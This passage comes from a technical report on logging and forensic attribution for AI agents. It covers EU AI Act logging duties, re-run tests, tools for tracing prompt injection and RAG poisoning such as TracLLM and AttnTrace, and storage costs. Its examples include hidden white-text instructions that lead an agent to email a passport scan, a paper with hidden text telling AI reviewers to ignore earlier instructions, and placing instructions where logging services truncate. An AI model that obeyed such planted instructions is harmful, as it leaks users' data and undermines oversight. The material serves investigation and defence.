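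A hash stored elsewhere when the session ended would help with the supplier's problem from earlier, where the operator keeps the log and would like to blame someone else. It would show whether the operator had changed the log afterwards, but not whether the log was complete to begin with. In the Copilot gap that Korman found, the entry was missing from the start, so a chain of hashes would still have verified.

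### How long model providers keep inputs

Model providers receive the full context of every call, but they keep copies only temporarily, mainly to detect abuse. In 2025, OpenAI's published default for its API was to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. An operator that kept no records of its own and discovered a leak six weeks later could have found that the provider had already deleted the evidence.

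Providers revise these periods, and some customers negotiate zero data retention. The terms in force on the day of the incident are the ones that matter. An operator that depends on them should check them in advance and, as soon as it suspects harm, ask the provider to preserve the data.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets logging rules for high-risk AI systems. These systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and those that form part of some regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

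Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring how it operates in use. The article doesn't list what each entry has to contain, and it doesn't mention web pages, documents or tool results.

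The wording of Article 12 allows both a narrow and a broad reading. Suppose an agent ranks job applications, and one applicant hides a line in white text asking for first place. On a narrow reading, a log with the file's identifier, the time and the score would arguably be enough, since it records the event. On a broader reading, the operator would also need to record the text of the application, because a log without the hidden line does little to help identify a risk.

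Article 12 names input data in only one place, a rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Their logs have to include at least:

- the start and end of each use,
- the reference database that the system checked,
- the input data for which the search led to a match, and
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

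Even here the duty covers only inputs that produced a match. It is also hard to reconcile with Sharif's draft, which is meant to support compliance with the Act but forbids raw inputs in the log. A biometric system that kept only the hash of a matching face would seem not to meet the duty, so its operator would need to keep the face itself in the separate store that the draft allows.

Article 19 requires the company that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market to keep the system's automatic logs. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system, which will often be the operator of an agent. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documents that financial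 services law already requires of them.

The duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. An operator that uses a model provider's own search tool holds at most what the provider returns. Anthropic's search tool returns the page text encrypted, and keeping it for the six-month minimum does not make it readable. Six calendar months last at least 181 days, so an operator whose only log was Microsoft's 180-day record for an outside AI application would fall slightly short of the minimum.

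None of these duties applies yet. High-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Sharif's draft appeared after the amendment but still gives the old date. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26(6).

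Even once these articles apply, none of them expressly requires an operator to keep the web pages, emails or documents that an agent read. The rule on biometric matches comes closest. For other high-risk systems, the case for keeping the text would rest on the general purposes in Article 12, and an operator that kept only references could argue that it had complied.

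## How a record shows that content caused an action

Suppose the operator of the hotel-booking agent has kept the page with its white text, the context of every model call, and the tool call that emailed the passport scan to a stranger. An investigator still has to show that the white text led to the email. The evidence comes in four grades, and stronger grades generally require more logged data.

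### Four grades of evidence

| Evidence | What the log has to hold |
|---|---|
| The content was in the context before the act | The final context of each model call, in order, with the source of each passage |
| Details of the act match the content | The exact arguments of the tool call, and the rest of the context, to check for other sources of the same detail |
| The model's stated reasoning cites the content | The reasoning text for the steps between reading and acting |
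| The act stops recurring when the investigator removes the content | Everything needed to run the agent again, including tool results, model version and settings |

Content that never reached the model before an act, either directly or through a note or summary, cannot have influenced that act. But the presence of a page is only weak evidence that it caused the act, because everything else the agent had read was there too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because its starting material comes from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider. They are discussing tests of agents, and reconstruction is probably harder in a company where outside suppliers also add tool descriptions.

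A matching detail is good evidence if it is distinctive. If the scan went to an email address that appears in the white text and nowhere else in the log, coincidence is very unlikely. A matching file name such as README is weak evidence, because most software projects have a file with that name. A match shows where a value came from, but not necessarily why the agent acted. An agent that emails a hotel to confirm a booking copies the address from the hotel's page, but it sends the email because the user asked for a booking.

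A text search finds values that the agent copied word for word, but it misses values the model worked out, such as an address that the page gave in encoded form. Agent-Sentry can help here because it has the agent label each value, for example as "copied" or "derived". Sequeira and Iqbal collect these labels by adding instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool, and they remove the extra fields before the tool runs. An investigator can check a "copied" label by searching the log, but a "derived" label is only a lead, since a hijacked model could fill it in wrongly.

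Stated reasoning can show how the model understood what it read. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important because intent often appears there before the model acts. If the model wrote, just after opening the page, that the hotel requires a passport scan for every booking, it probably mistook the planted line for a booking rule rather than knowingly obeying a stranger. Public information about EchoLeak was not enough to determine which of these happened in that case. Reasoning that doesn't mention the page is only weak evidence that the page had no effect, because a model can act on something without writing about it.

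Asking the model afterwards what caused an action is less reliable than reading what it wrote at the time, because an attacker who can influence the action can also influence the model's explanation. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o numbered passages and a wrong answer that some of them had caused, and asked it to cite the passages responsible. When the planted passages made false claims, 77–88% of the citations were correct. When the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to each planted passage, the figure fell to 37–55%.

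### The re-run test

In a re-run test, the investigator runs the agent again from the recorded inputs with the suspect content kept, removed or altered, and compares how often the action recurs. In an invented example, the hotel agent emails the passport scan in 18 of 20 runs with the page intact, and in 0 of 20 with only the white text removed.

This difference is far too large to be luck. If the white text had no effect, chance alone would put all 18 acts in the first group less than once in 100 million tries. But 0 of 20 does not mean that the agent would never send the scan without the text. If it does so at a true rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no cases in 20 runs is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

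(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

At the usual 95% confidence level, the investigator can say only that the true rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a recurrence, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

The remaining uncertainty does little to help the attacker. Even if the agent sent the scan in 14% of runs without the white text, the text would still account for most of the times it sent the scan in the 18 runs. The uncertainty matters more to the operator, because an agent that emails passports to strangers unprompted in even a few percent of runs has a serious fault.

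A less clear-cut result would be that the agent sends the documents in 18 of 20 runs with the text and 6 of 20 without it. The text then accounts for about 12 of the 18 cases, so it probably caused the original action, but the agent might have sent the documents anyway. The investigator would have found two problems, a planted instruction and an agent too ready to send documents.

The test is less reliable for showing that a page was harmless. If a planted instruction works on average once in 50 runs, there is about a two-in-three chance that the act won't recur in 20 runs with the page intact. An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people can still profit from that rate. If the act doesn't recur, the investigator should run more tests before concluding that the page was harmless.

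Replacing only the suspect passage, ideally with neutral text of about the same length, is a better test than deleting the whole hotel page. Deleting the page would also remove the price, and without the price the agent might never reach the booking step at which it sent the scan. The agent would then not send the scan, whether or not the white text had caused it to do so in the original run.

### Feeding back the recorded tool results

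During the test, the scaffold has to answer the agent's tool calls with the recorded results instead of running the tools. The live page may have changed since the incident, and a working email tool would send the passport scan to the stranger again. The original action may also have changed what the tools return. If the payroll server from the earlier example is already off, checking it during the test will return an error that the original agent never saw.

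If the agent does something new, the recording has no result to return. Without the white text, for example, the hotel agent might open a fourth hotel's page that the original agent never requested. The investigator could then stop the run, let the agent continue in an isolated copy of its environment, or supply a plausible result. Each option can affect the count, so the investigator needs to choose one before starting and apply it to both groups.

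A quicker test reruns only the last model call before the action, with the suspect passage removed, and checks whether the model takes the same next step. This needs no further tool results, but it can wrongly suggest that a page had no effect. Suppose the agent read the white text at step 5, wrote a plan to send the scan at step 6, and sent it at step 9. If the investigator deletes the white text from the context of step 9 but leaves the plan, the agent may still send the scan in every run. To avoid this, the investigator should start from the call in which the page first appeared, so that the model writes its plans again without the passage. If the page also reached the model through a memory file or a summary, the investigator has to remove the passage there too.

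### What can spoil the test

*Random variation.* Most deployed models choose each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions, which is why the test compares counts over many runs. Researchers often reduce this randomness. In the TracLLM experiments, for example, the model always picked the most likely next word. An investigator who does the same gets a repeatable result, but the agent was probably running under different settings at the time. The log should therefore include the original settings.

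*Retired models.* Providers withdraw old models, and a newer one may have been trained to resist the same trick. If the newer model ignores the white text in all 20 runs, that is not evidence about the model that sent the scan. An investigator should run the test while the original model is still available. An operator that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy.

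The test assumes that the log holds everything the model received. An investigator could perhaps send back the encrypted page text from Anthropic's web search tool for a re-run, but could remove only whole search results, not individual sentences.

*Two planted passages.* An attacker may plant the same instruction in two places, or split it so that neither half works alone. Removing one passage at a time gives the wrong answer when the instruction is duplicated, and testing each passage alone gives the wrong answer when it is split. The invented numbers below show both cases.

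| Passages left in the context | Either passage is enough | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| A only | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| B only | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Neither | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With all four combinations, the investigator can tell the cases apart. This soon becomes impractical, because ten suspect passages have 1,024 combinations.

### TracLLM's search through a long context

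The re-run test works best when the investigator already suspects a particular passage. If the context holds 200 passages and none looks wrong, removing each one in turn and re-running the agent 20 times would take 4,000 runs, and could still miss an instruction that appears in more than one passage. Several research groups have built methods that narrow the search.

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to find the few passages that contributed most to an output. Its inputs are the instruction, the context cut into passages, the output, and the number of passages to report, which is five by default. With 200 passages, it works as follows:

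1. It splits the context into eight groups of 25 passages.
2. It scores each group by how much the group raises the probability that the model produces the recorded output.
3. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, discards the rest and splits each remaining group in half.
4. It repeats the scoring and splitting until each group holds a single passage, which takes about six rounds.

The main scoring method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint reward fairly among players. TracLLM adds the groups to the context one at a time in a random order, measures each group's effect, and repeats this for 20 orders:

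score of G = average of [P(output | earlier groups and G) − P(output | earlier groups)]

Using different orders helps identify passages that work only together. For example, a model might conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie because it read in one passage that Alice is taller than Bob and in another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage has much effect alone, but whichever comes later in the order gets a high score because it completes the argument. To keep uninformative orders from lowering that score, TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of each group's results. It also scores each passage by removing it and by testing it alone, then uses the highest of the three scores.

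The researchers tested TracLLM on stories, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia paragraphs averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in each document, cut the text into 100-word passages, and checked whether TracLLM found the passages containing the instruction. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. In a separate test, they planted false documents in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the model answered from the 50 texts that a search returned.

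Between 94% and 98% of the passages TracLLM reported in the long documents were planted. It found 77–84% of all the planted passages and missed the rest partly because it could report only five and an instruction sometimes spanned two. In a version with three planted instructions, removing the five reported passages cut the attack's success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less. This is strong evidence that the reported passages caused the attack to succeed, because it comes from running the model again without them.

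When two planted passages had to work together, TracLLM found 95% of them, whereas testing each passage alone found 14%. Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM always finds the responsible passages when the output needs every passage in a set, or when any one of them is enough, provided the set is no larger than the number of passages it reports. Real agents don't always meet these conditions, since a planted line may work only some of the time.

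TracLLM needs the probability that the model assigned to its output, which some providers do not disclose. For those models, it can compare the wording of the outputs instead. This comparison worked about as well with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the standard method did with Llama. The main drawback is that tracing one output in the long documents took 6 to 11 minutes on a server with four high-end graphics processors, which is slow for a live defence but acceptable for an investigation.

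### AttnTrace's use of attention weights

To produce each word, a language model computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes at that point. One way to trace an output is to average the weights between each passage and the output, and report the passages with the highest averages. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports two problems with this method. Attention tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest mostly add noise to the average. Also, if several passages push the model towards the same output, they share the attention, so none of them stands out. If the model treats *m* tokens as identical, each can receive at most 1/*m* of the attention.

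AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens with the highest weights in each passage. It also draws 30 random samples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and averages each passage's scores over the samples. A sample is less likely than the full context to contain several planted passages, so each planted passage in it gets more of the attention.

The researchers ran AttnTrace on the same tests as TracLLM. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with five planted texts, as ranges over three sets of questions.

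| Method | Reported passages that were planted: instructions | Reported passages that were planted: false documents | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 24–34% | 19–464 |
| Asking the model to cite passages | 21–25% | 61–74% | 1–3 |
| Testing each passage alone | 94–98% | 74–87% | 2–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 78–89% | 96–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 89–96% | 6–44 |

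AttnTrace was the most accurate and took a small fraction of TracLLM's time. Testing each passage alone also did well, because every planted passage could cause the wrong answer by itself. When two passages had to work together, AttnTrace matched TracLLM, finding 98% of the planted instructions.

AttnTrace needs the model's attention weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release. For closed models, it therefore uses Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in to analyze the outputs they produced. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other closed models, this method found 87–92% of the instructions planted in their contexts. Removing the passages it reported reduced the attack's success rate from 38–82% to 3% or less.

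Llama's attention shows which passages Llama connects with the output, but the model that acted may have used others. Llama probably worked well as a stand-in because the planted text contained an open request for the answer that the original model gave. An investigator could use Llama to pick out a few suspect passages quickly, then run the re-run test on the original model.

One case study closely resembles the hotel page. A published paper contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to ignore earlier instructions and give a positive review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the paper and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the passage with the hidden text. This is a single example, and the researchers already knew where the hidden text was.

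AttnTrace can also improve tools that detect planted instructions. One such tool, DataSentinel, flagged every long context as malicious, including the clean ones. When it was given only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts but missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack.

### Tracing planted documents in a searchable collection

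Other methods start from a collection of documents. They apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve documents for the model, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does.

RAGForensics (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It finds the five texts in the collection that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the flagged texts and searches again until the results contain five texts that the model considers harmless. It needs full access to the collection, but not to the internals of the search model or the language model.

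Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three collections and three kinds of attack, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. GPT-4o-mini judged the texts and classified at least 97.4% of them correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. The search should take little compute, with about ten short model calls if the five planted texts rank highest. The method also worked when attackers added a line claiming that the text supported the correct answer.

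RAGForensics uses a model to judge what a text is meant to do, but it doesn't test what effect the text had. The method also needs a specific wrong answer to trace, so it cannot find texts planted to produce random errors.

Much of the same team then built RAGOrigin. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue that RAGForensics fails when attackers disguise the link between a planted text and the answer. RAGOrigin ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into small batches. It gives the model one batch at a time, checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer, and stops when enough batches produce a different answer. It then scores each text it has examined on three measures: its similarity to the question in the search system, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It averages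 these scores and uses clustering to separate planted texts from harmless ones, so nobody has to set a cut-off.

RAGOrigin needs no access to model internals either. Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, one of them with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 kinds of attack, including three designed to evade it. They report high accuracy throughout and only slightly more computation. However, two of its three measures depend on how well a text matches the question. A harmless page on the right subject will score high on both, so an investigator should confirm a high score with a re-run test.

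Both methods search the collection as it stands during the investigation, so neither can find a planted document that an attacker has since deleted. RAGCharacter, described in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), avoids this problem by starting from a log. During normal operation, it records the question, the answer, the document identifiers, where each passage begins and ends, and the exact text that entered the prompt. After someone reports a wrong answer, it narrows the logged text down to a few suspect phrases, hides each one while leaving the surrounding text in place, and asks the model again. For comparison, it also tries dropping the whole passage.

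This is essentially a small re-run test, and it works with closed models because it needs only their answers. Its cost depends mainly on how many times the investigator lets it query the model. Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on two question-answering collections, five kinds of attack and six models. They report that, of the methods they compared, it best balanced finding the planted words with not flagging the legitimate text around them. That precision matters to the owner of a long document in which an outsider has changed one sentence.

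### How far the results apply to agents

Most of these tests use question answering, where the output is a short answer and the planted text usually contains that answer or an instruction to give it. The link between content and action is harder to establish when an agent reads something at step 5 and acts on it at step 90, because the investigator may need to trace the action to a plan, and then the plan to the page that led to it.

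An agent's context can also be many times longer than the test documents, and the computation TracLLM needs grows at least in proportion to context length. AttnTrace is faster, but Llama-3.1-8B accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so an investigator would have to split a longer context or use another stand-in. Many tool results also don't divide neatly into 100-word passages. A table of server names, for example, might make sense only with its heading.

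Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence on agents. They tested TracLLM on a healthcare agent that drew on 50 records of its past experience. Three of the records were malicious and made the agent take a harmful action in 74–93% of cases. TracLLM found 98–100% of the malicious records, and removing the five records it reported cut the attack's success rate to 0–7%. AttnTrace repeated the test, also with high accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the malicious records were already in one short context, so the test did not involve a long chain of steps.

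Some security tools also re-run the agent. MELON, a defence described in *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), hides part of the agent's input and looks for actions that do not depend on the user's task. This is the reverse of the re-run test, which keeps the task and removes the suspect content. If the hotel agent still sends the passport scan without the user's request, the instruction almost certainly came from somewhere else. *ASPIRE* searches for weaknesses in agents, and it counts a case only if the harmful act happened and the recorded steps link it to the planted content.

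### When the content is misleading

Misleading content is harder to investigate because the agent seems to have done what the user asked, so an investigator could easily overlook the evidence. In the payroll example, three of the four grades of evidence are easy to obtain. The wiki page was in the context, the server's name matches, and the model probably cited the page openly, since it looked like an ordinary source.

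Tools that look for planted instructions will not flag the page. Hiding the user's request does not expose the problem either, because without the request the agent has no reason to shut anything down. Methods that measure a passage's effect on the output can still work, as the results for false documents show. But those tests were fairly easy, because PoisonedRAG, the attack behind most of the false documents, puts the target question itself into each text so that the search will find it. A real wiki page that has gone out of date is much less conspicuous.

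The re-run test also needs a different design, because removing the false line leaves the agent without information about the server, and it might ask the user or look elsewhere. Correcting the line shows what the agent would have done with the truth, which is usually more useful, but the investigator needs to know what was true that day. Running both versions is best, because an agent that shuts the server down even without the line is guessing.

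Suppose the agent shuts down the payroll server in 19 of 20 runs with the false line and in 0 of 20 with the corrected one. The false line clearly caused the shutdown. Suppose the investigator then restores the false line and adds an instruction to check for active connections before shutting anything down, and the agent shuts the server down in 1 of 20 runs. The missing instruction was also a cause, in the same sense. A request for human approval before any shutdown might also have prevented the harm. The investigator can use the test to show that each change would have helped, but not to decide whether the wiki's editor, the operator or the company that built the scaffold should have made one.

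Google's AI Overviews answer search queries with a generated summary. In a well-known case, a summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in response to a question about why the cheese slides off. Wang and colleagues, who use the case to motivate TracLLM, trace the advice to a joke in a Reddit comment. The comment caused the answer, but its writer was not trying to deceive anyone. Google's software selected the joke as a source, and its model presented it as serious advice.

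An answer can match a false document without being caused by it. In one of the question sets that Wang and colleagues used, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 17% of the time with nothing planted. In their work on RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the suspect texts and asking again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that the attack did not cause it. With an agent, the investigator would have to repeat this many times, since a single run without the texts proves little.

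Websites also copy from each other, so the same error may appear on several pages that the agent read. As with two planted instructions, correcting only one of them may leave the action unchanged. An investigator who tests the pages one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them caused the action, so the investigator has to correct every copy at once.

A re-run also cannot show whether someone planted a false statement on purpose, because a deliberate lie and an honest mistake with the same wording have the same effect on the model. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the page's edit history, including who added the line and when, which the agent's log will not normally contain.

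## How much storage full capture takes

For the re-run test, an investigator needs everything the model received. That text takes little space if the operator stores each item once, but far more if the operator saves every model call in full, as simple logging software does.

### Why the log grows faster than the task

If an agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 8,000 tokens to the context, the total is 400,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb is four bytes per token, so each step adds about 32 KB of text. Storing each addition once takes about 1.6 MB.

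Each model call also sends all the earlier material again. If the operator saves every input in full, the first call takes 32 KB, the second 64 KB and the fiftieth 1.6 MB. For a task of *n* steps that each add *s*, the total is:

s + 2s + … + ns = s × n(n + 1)/2

Storing every input in full for a 50-step task takes 32 KB × 1,275, or 40.8 MB. For n steps, this is (n + 1)/2 times as much as storing each item once, or 25.5 times as much here. A 100-step task would take 3.2 MB with each item stored once and about 162 MB with every input in full, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the storage for full inputs.

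The rule of thumb for bytes per token is rough. For *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, the blogger 0xkato pointed Codex at a local server that saved each request and returned a scripted reply. The first request, for a 16-character prompt, was 42,980 bytes and about 9,435 tokens, or 4.6 bytes per token. A long command output that Codex added later averaged about 2.8 bytes per token.

Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's API lets a scaffold refer to an earlier response instead of resending the history, but Codex doesn't use this option, partly to support customers with zero data retention. A scaffold that does use it sends only new material, so a log of its requests stays small, but the operator has to reconstruct what the model received.

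Compaction slows the growth. If the scaffold in the example emptied the context after 25 steps and the summary took no space, the full inputs would total 20.8 MB instead of 40.8 MB. Keeping only the final input would save more space, but the operator would lose the first half of the task, because compaction would have removed it from that input.

### What a million tasks cost

A million such tasks produce 1.6 TB if the operator stores each item once and 40.8 TB if it saves every input. The table prices both on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, at US East rates. Amazon's standard rate for object storage, which holds files cheaply, was $0.023 per GB per month in September 2026. Log platforms also make entries searchable and charge for taking them in. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* gives the rates for CloudWatch, Amazon's log platform.

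| Charge | Each item once (1.6 TB) | Every full input (40.8 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage, $0.023 per GB per month | $37 a month | $938 a month |
| CloudWatch ingestion, $0.50 per GB | $800 once | $20,400 once |
| CloudWatch ingestion, infrequent-access class, $0.25 per GB | $400 once | $10,200 once |
| One search through everything in CloudWatch, $0.005 per GB | $8 | $204 |

Even the most expensive option costs only about two cents per task, and the cheapest costs less than a hundredth of a cent per task each month. Volume discounts can narrow the gap. AWS (2025) announced pricing for logs from Lambda, its service for running code on demand, that falls from $0.50 to $0.05 per GB as volume grows. Ingesting 40.8 TB at the lowest rate would cost about $2,040, but an operator pays that rate only on the volume that reaches the lowest tier.

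Storing many small files adds costs that the price per gigabyte doesn't include. AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page for object storage uses a charge of $0.005 per 1,000 writes in a worked example. At that rate, saving 50 results from each of a million tasks as separate files would cost $250, nearly seven times the first month's storage. The cheaper infrequent-access classes also bill any file under 128 KB as if it were 128 KB. At $0.0125 per GB, the 50 million files would cost about $80 a month there, more than twice as much as in standard storage. Packing each task's results into one file avoids both problems, but the operator then has to keep an index of where each result begins.

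### Screenshots, PDFs and raw files

Images can quickly take up more storage than text. When 0xkato attached a large picture to a prompt, Codex shrank it to 1,600 by 1,600 pixels and sent it as 71,666 characters of base64, an encoding that turns a file into ordinary characters and makes it about a third larger. The resized picture itself was about 54 KB. It was a synthetic colour gradient, and a real screenshot with photographs could be much larger.

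If an agent took 50 screenshots of that size and the scaffold kept them all in the context, the full inputs would contain about 91 MB of image data. The 50 decoded pictures, each saved once, would take 2.7 MB. An operator that decodes images before saving them should record the encoding, so that an investigator can send the model the same input again.

An agent that fetches PDFs and raw web pages receives more bytes than its final context contains. If each step of a 50-step task fetches a 2 MB PDF from which the tool extracts 32 KB of text, the PDFs take 100 MB, 62.5 times as much as the text. At standard object-storage rates, storing the PDFs from a million such tasks would cost about $2,300 a month. Each file arrives only once, so this total grows in proportion to the number of steps, not its square. The best way to reduce it is to keep a single copy of each file, even if several agents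 open it.

### Storing each item once

*Content-addressed storage* keeps one copy of each distinct item, under the item's own hash. It works as follows:

1. The scaffold receives a page, an email or a tool result, and the logging software computes its hash.
2. If the store already has an item under that hash, the software saves nothing new. Otherwise it saves the item.
3. For each model call, the log holds an ordered list of hashes. An investigator rebuilds the context by fetching the items in that order.

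If a thousand agents read the same wiki page, a content-addressed store holds one copy and a thousand pointers. It also saves space within a task. In 0xkato's tests, Codex kept every copy of a repeated command output in the context, whereas the store would hold only one.

Deduplication saves space only when copies match exactly, so a page that displays the current time would produce a new copy at every visit. Encryption can also prevent matches, because two copies of a document encrypted under different keys look like unrelated data. An operator that wants a separate key for each customer can share copies only within each customer's records.

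The pointers also take up space. A SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters, so the lists of hashes for the 50-step task need about 82 KB, compared with 1.6 MB for the content. But each call's list repeats the one before it and adds an entry, so the total size of the lists also grows with the square of the task's length. At about 1,000 steps, the lists would take as much space as the content. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agent runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

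Storing *deltas* avoids this repetition. The log entry for each call identifies the previous call and holds only what is new. This suits Codex, which normally appends new items and leaves earlier ones unchanged so that OpenAI can reuse computation from the previous call. Even when a user changes the working directory or permissions, Codex usually appends a message instead of editing an old one.

In 0xkato's recording of a scripted bug fix, the ten requests ranged from 44,189 to 52,389 bytes and totaled about 483 KB. The last request contained everything the earlier ones had added, so storing each new part once, as a delta, would take about 52 KB, or 89% less. This ninefold reduction is larger than the formula's 5.5 because most of every request was a fixed block of instructions and tool descriptions. A real session would add more at each step, since the scripted replies contained little text.

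The method fails if the software assumes, without checking, that each request extends the last. Compaction and the removal of old results both break the sequence. Outside tool suppliers can also change their list of tools during a session, and Bolin mentions an early bug in Codex that listed tools in an inconsistent order. The software should compare each request with the previous one and save a complete list of items when the new one doesn't extend it. Also saving a complete list at regular intervals, such as every 50 calls, limits the damage if an entry goes missing.

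*Compression* shrinks what remains by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies. It works well on text and page source but adds little for images and PDFs, which are usually compressed already. It's also a poor substitute for deltas. Gzip, which Datadog's *Send logs* recommends for sending logs, can point back only 32 KB, and from the third call of the example onwards, the previous copy of any passage is at least 64 KB earlier in the file. Methods with a longer range, such as Zstandard with a large window, can remove the repetition, but reading one call may then require decompressing many others.

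### Where logging services cut entries short

Services that collect logs limit the size of each entry. Datadog truncates anything over 1 MB and still returns a success code, so the scaffold gets no warning. Google Cloud truncates or discards data when a log record is too large. Sumo Logic raised its limit from 64 KB to 256 KB and now splits long lines less often, according to *Increased Maximum Log Message Size to 256KB (Search)* (2026).

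Microsoft's *Azure Monitor service limits*, in an edition from about 2024, describes the truncation of long fields and lists much lower limits for Application Insights, its service for monitoring software. Limits change, and AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Logs increases maximum log event size to 1 MB* (2025) announces one such change. An operator should therefore send a long test entry and read it back to check that it is complete.

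The last column of the table shows the first call in the 50-step example that would exceed each limit if the operator logged each input as one entry.

| Service and field | Limit | First call that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Application Insights property | 8,192 characters | 1st |
| Microsoft, Application Insights trace message | 32,768 characters | 2nd |
| Microsoft, Logs Ingestion API field | 64 KB | 3rd |
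| Google Cloud, attribute value | 64 KB | 3rd |
| Google Cloud, log entry | 256 KB | 9th |
| Sumo Logic, message | 256 KB | 9th |
| Datadog, log | 1 MB | 32nd or 33rd |
| AWS, CloudWatch log event | 1 MB | 32nd or 33rd |

A service that truncates usually keeps the beginning of an entry and drops the end, which in an agent's context is what the agent read most recently. Suppose the hotel agent opens the page with the white text at step 45 and emails the passport scan at step 46. With a 1 MB limit, the entries for both calls would stop at material from around step 31. The white text would be missing from every entry, and an investigator who didn't notice the cut could wrongly clear the hotel.

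Storing each result as its own entry solves most of this, because a 32 KB result fits within every limit in the table except the 8,192-character one. Longer results can still be cut off, and an attacker can exploit published limits by putting the instruction at the bottom of a very long page.

The scaffold's truncation can make the mismatch worse. When Codex shortened a 20,000-line file in 0xkato's tests, it kept the beginning and the end, and the request grew by about 41,000 bytes. If an operator logged that result as an Application Insights trace message, roughly the last 8,500 characters would be missing from the log, including any instruction on the file's final line that the model had received.

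Google's *Handle long log entries with split logs* describes a remedy for Fleet Engine, the company's software for managing vehicle fleets. Fleet Engine can split a long entry into parts and give each part a shared identifier, its position in the series and the total number of parts. An investigator can then reassemble the entry and see whether a part is missing. Alternatively, the operator can keep the text in object storage and put only a reference in the log, as OpenTelemetry recommends for busy systems. In either case, the log should include the content's original length so that any later cut is easy to detect.

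### Why random sampling misses incidents

Keeping only a random sample of the logs works well for measuring performance. Suppose 5% of a million tasks run slowly. An estimate from a 1% sample, or about 10,000 tasks, will usually fall between 4.6% and 5.4%, which is accurate enough to decide whether the system needs attention.

An incident investigation needs the record of one particular task. If the operator keeps 1% of tasks at random, there is a 99% chance that it has no record of that one. With *k* separate incidents, the chance of having at least one of them on record is:

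1 − 0.99^k

With a random 1% sample, the chance of capturing at least one of ten incidents is about 10%, and it takes 299 incidents to reach 95%. If an attacker sent the same email to thousands of users, the sample would probably include a copy. The operator could use that copy to study how the attack worked, but still wouldn't know what happened to most of the victims.

Kirgis and colleagues advise that a log search for rare, serious acts, such as an agent deleting a database, should miss as few real cases as possible, since a few false alarms are easy to check by hand. Sampling the logs works against this because it can discard those cases before anyone searches for them.

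Sampling also saves less once the operator has removed the repetition. A 1% sample of full inputs from the million tasks takes 408 GB, which costs about $9 a month in object storage, compared with $37 for storing one copy of every item from every task. An operator that still wants to sample should sample whole tasks, because discarding individual calls leaves gaps in a chain of deltas.

Keeping every task that ended in an error or a complaint is better than choosing at random, but it misses harm that nobody notices at the time. The hotel agent could email the passport scan, book the cheapest room and finish without an error. A rule based on the agent's actions, such as keeping every task in which it sent a message, deleted something or made a payment, would do better here. Even that rule could miss a leak like EchoLeak, in which private data left through Copilot's answer.

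## Keeping a link or a hash instead of a copy

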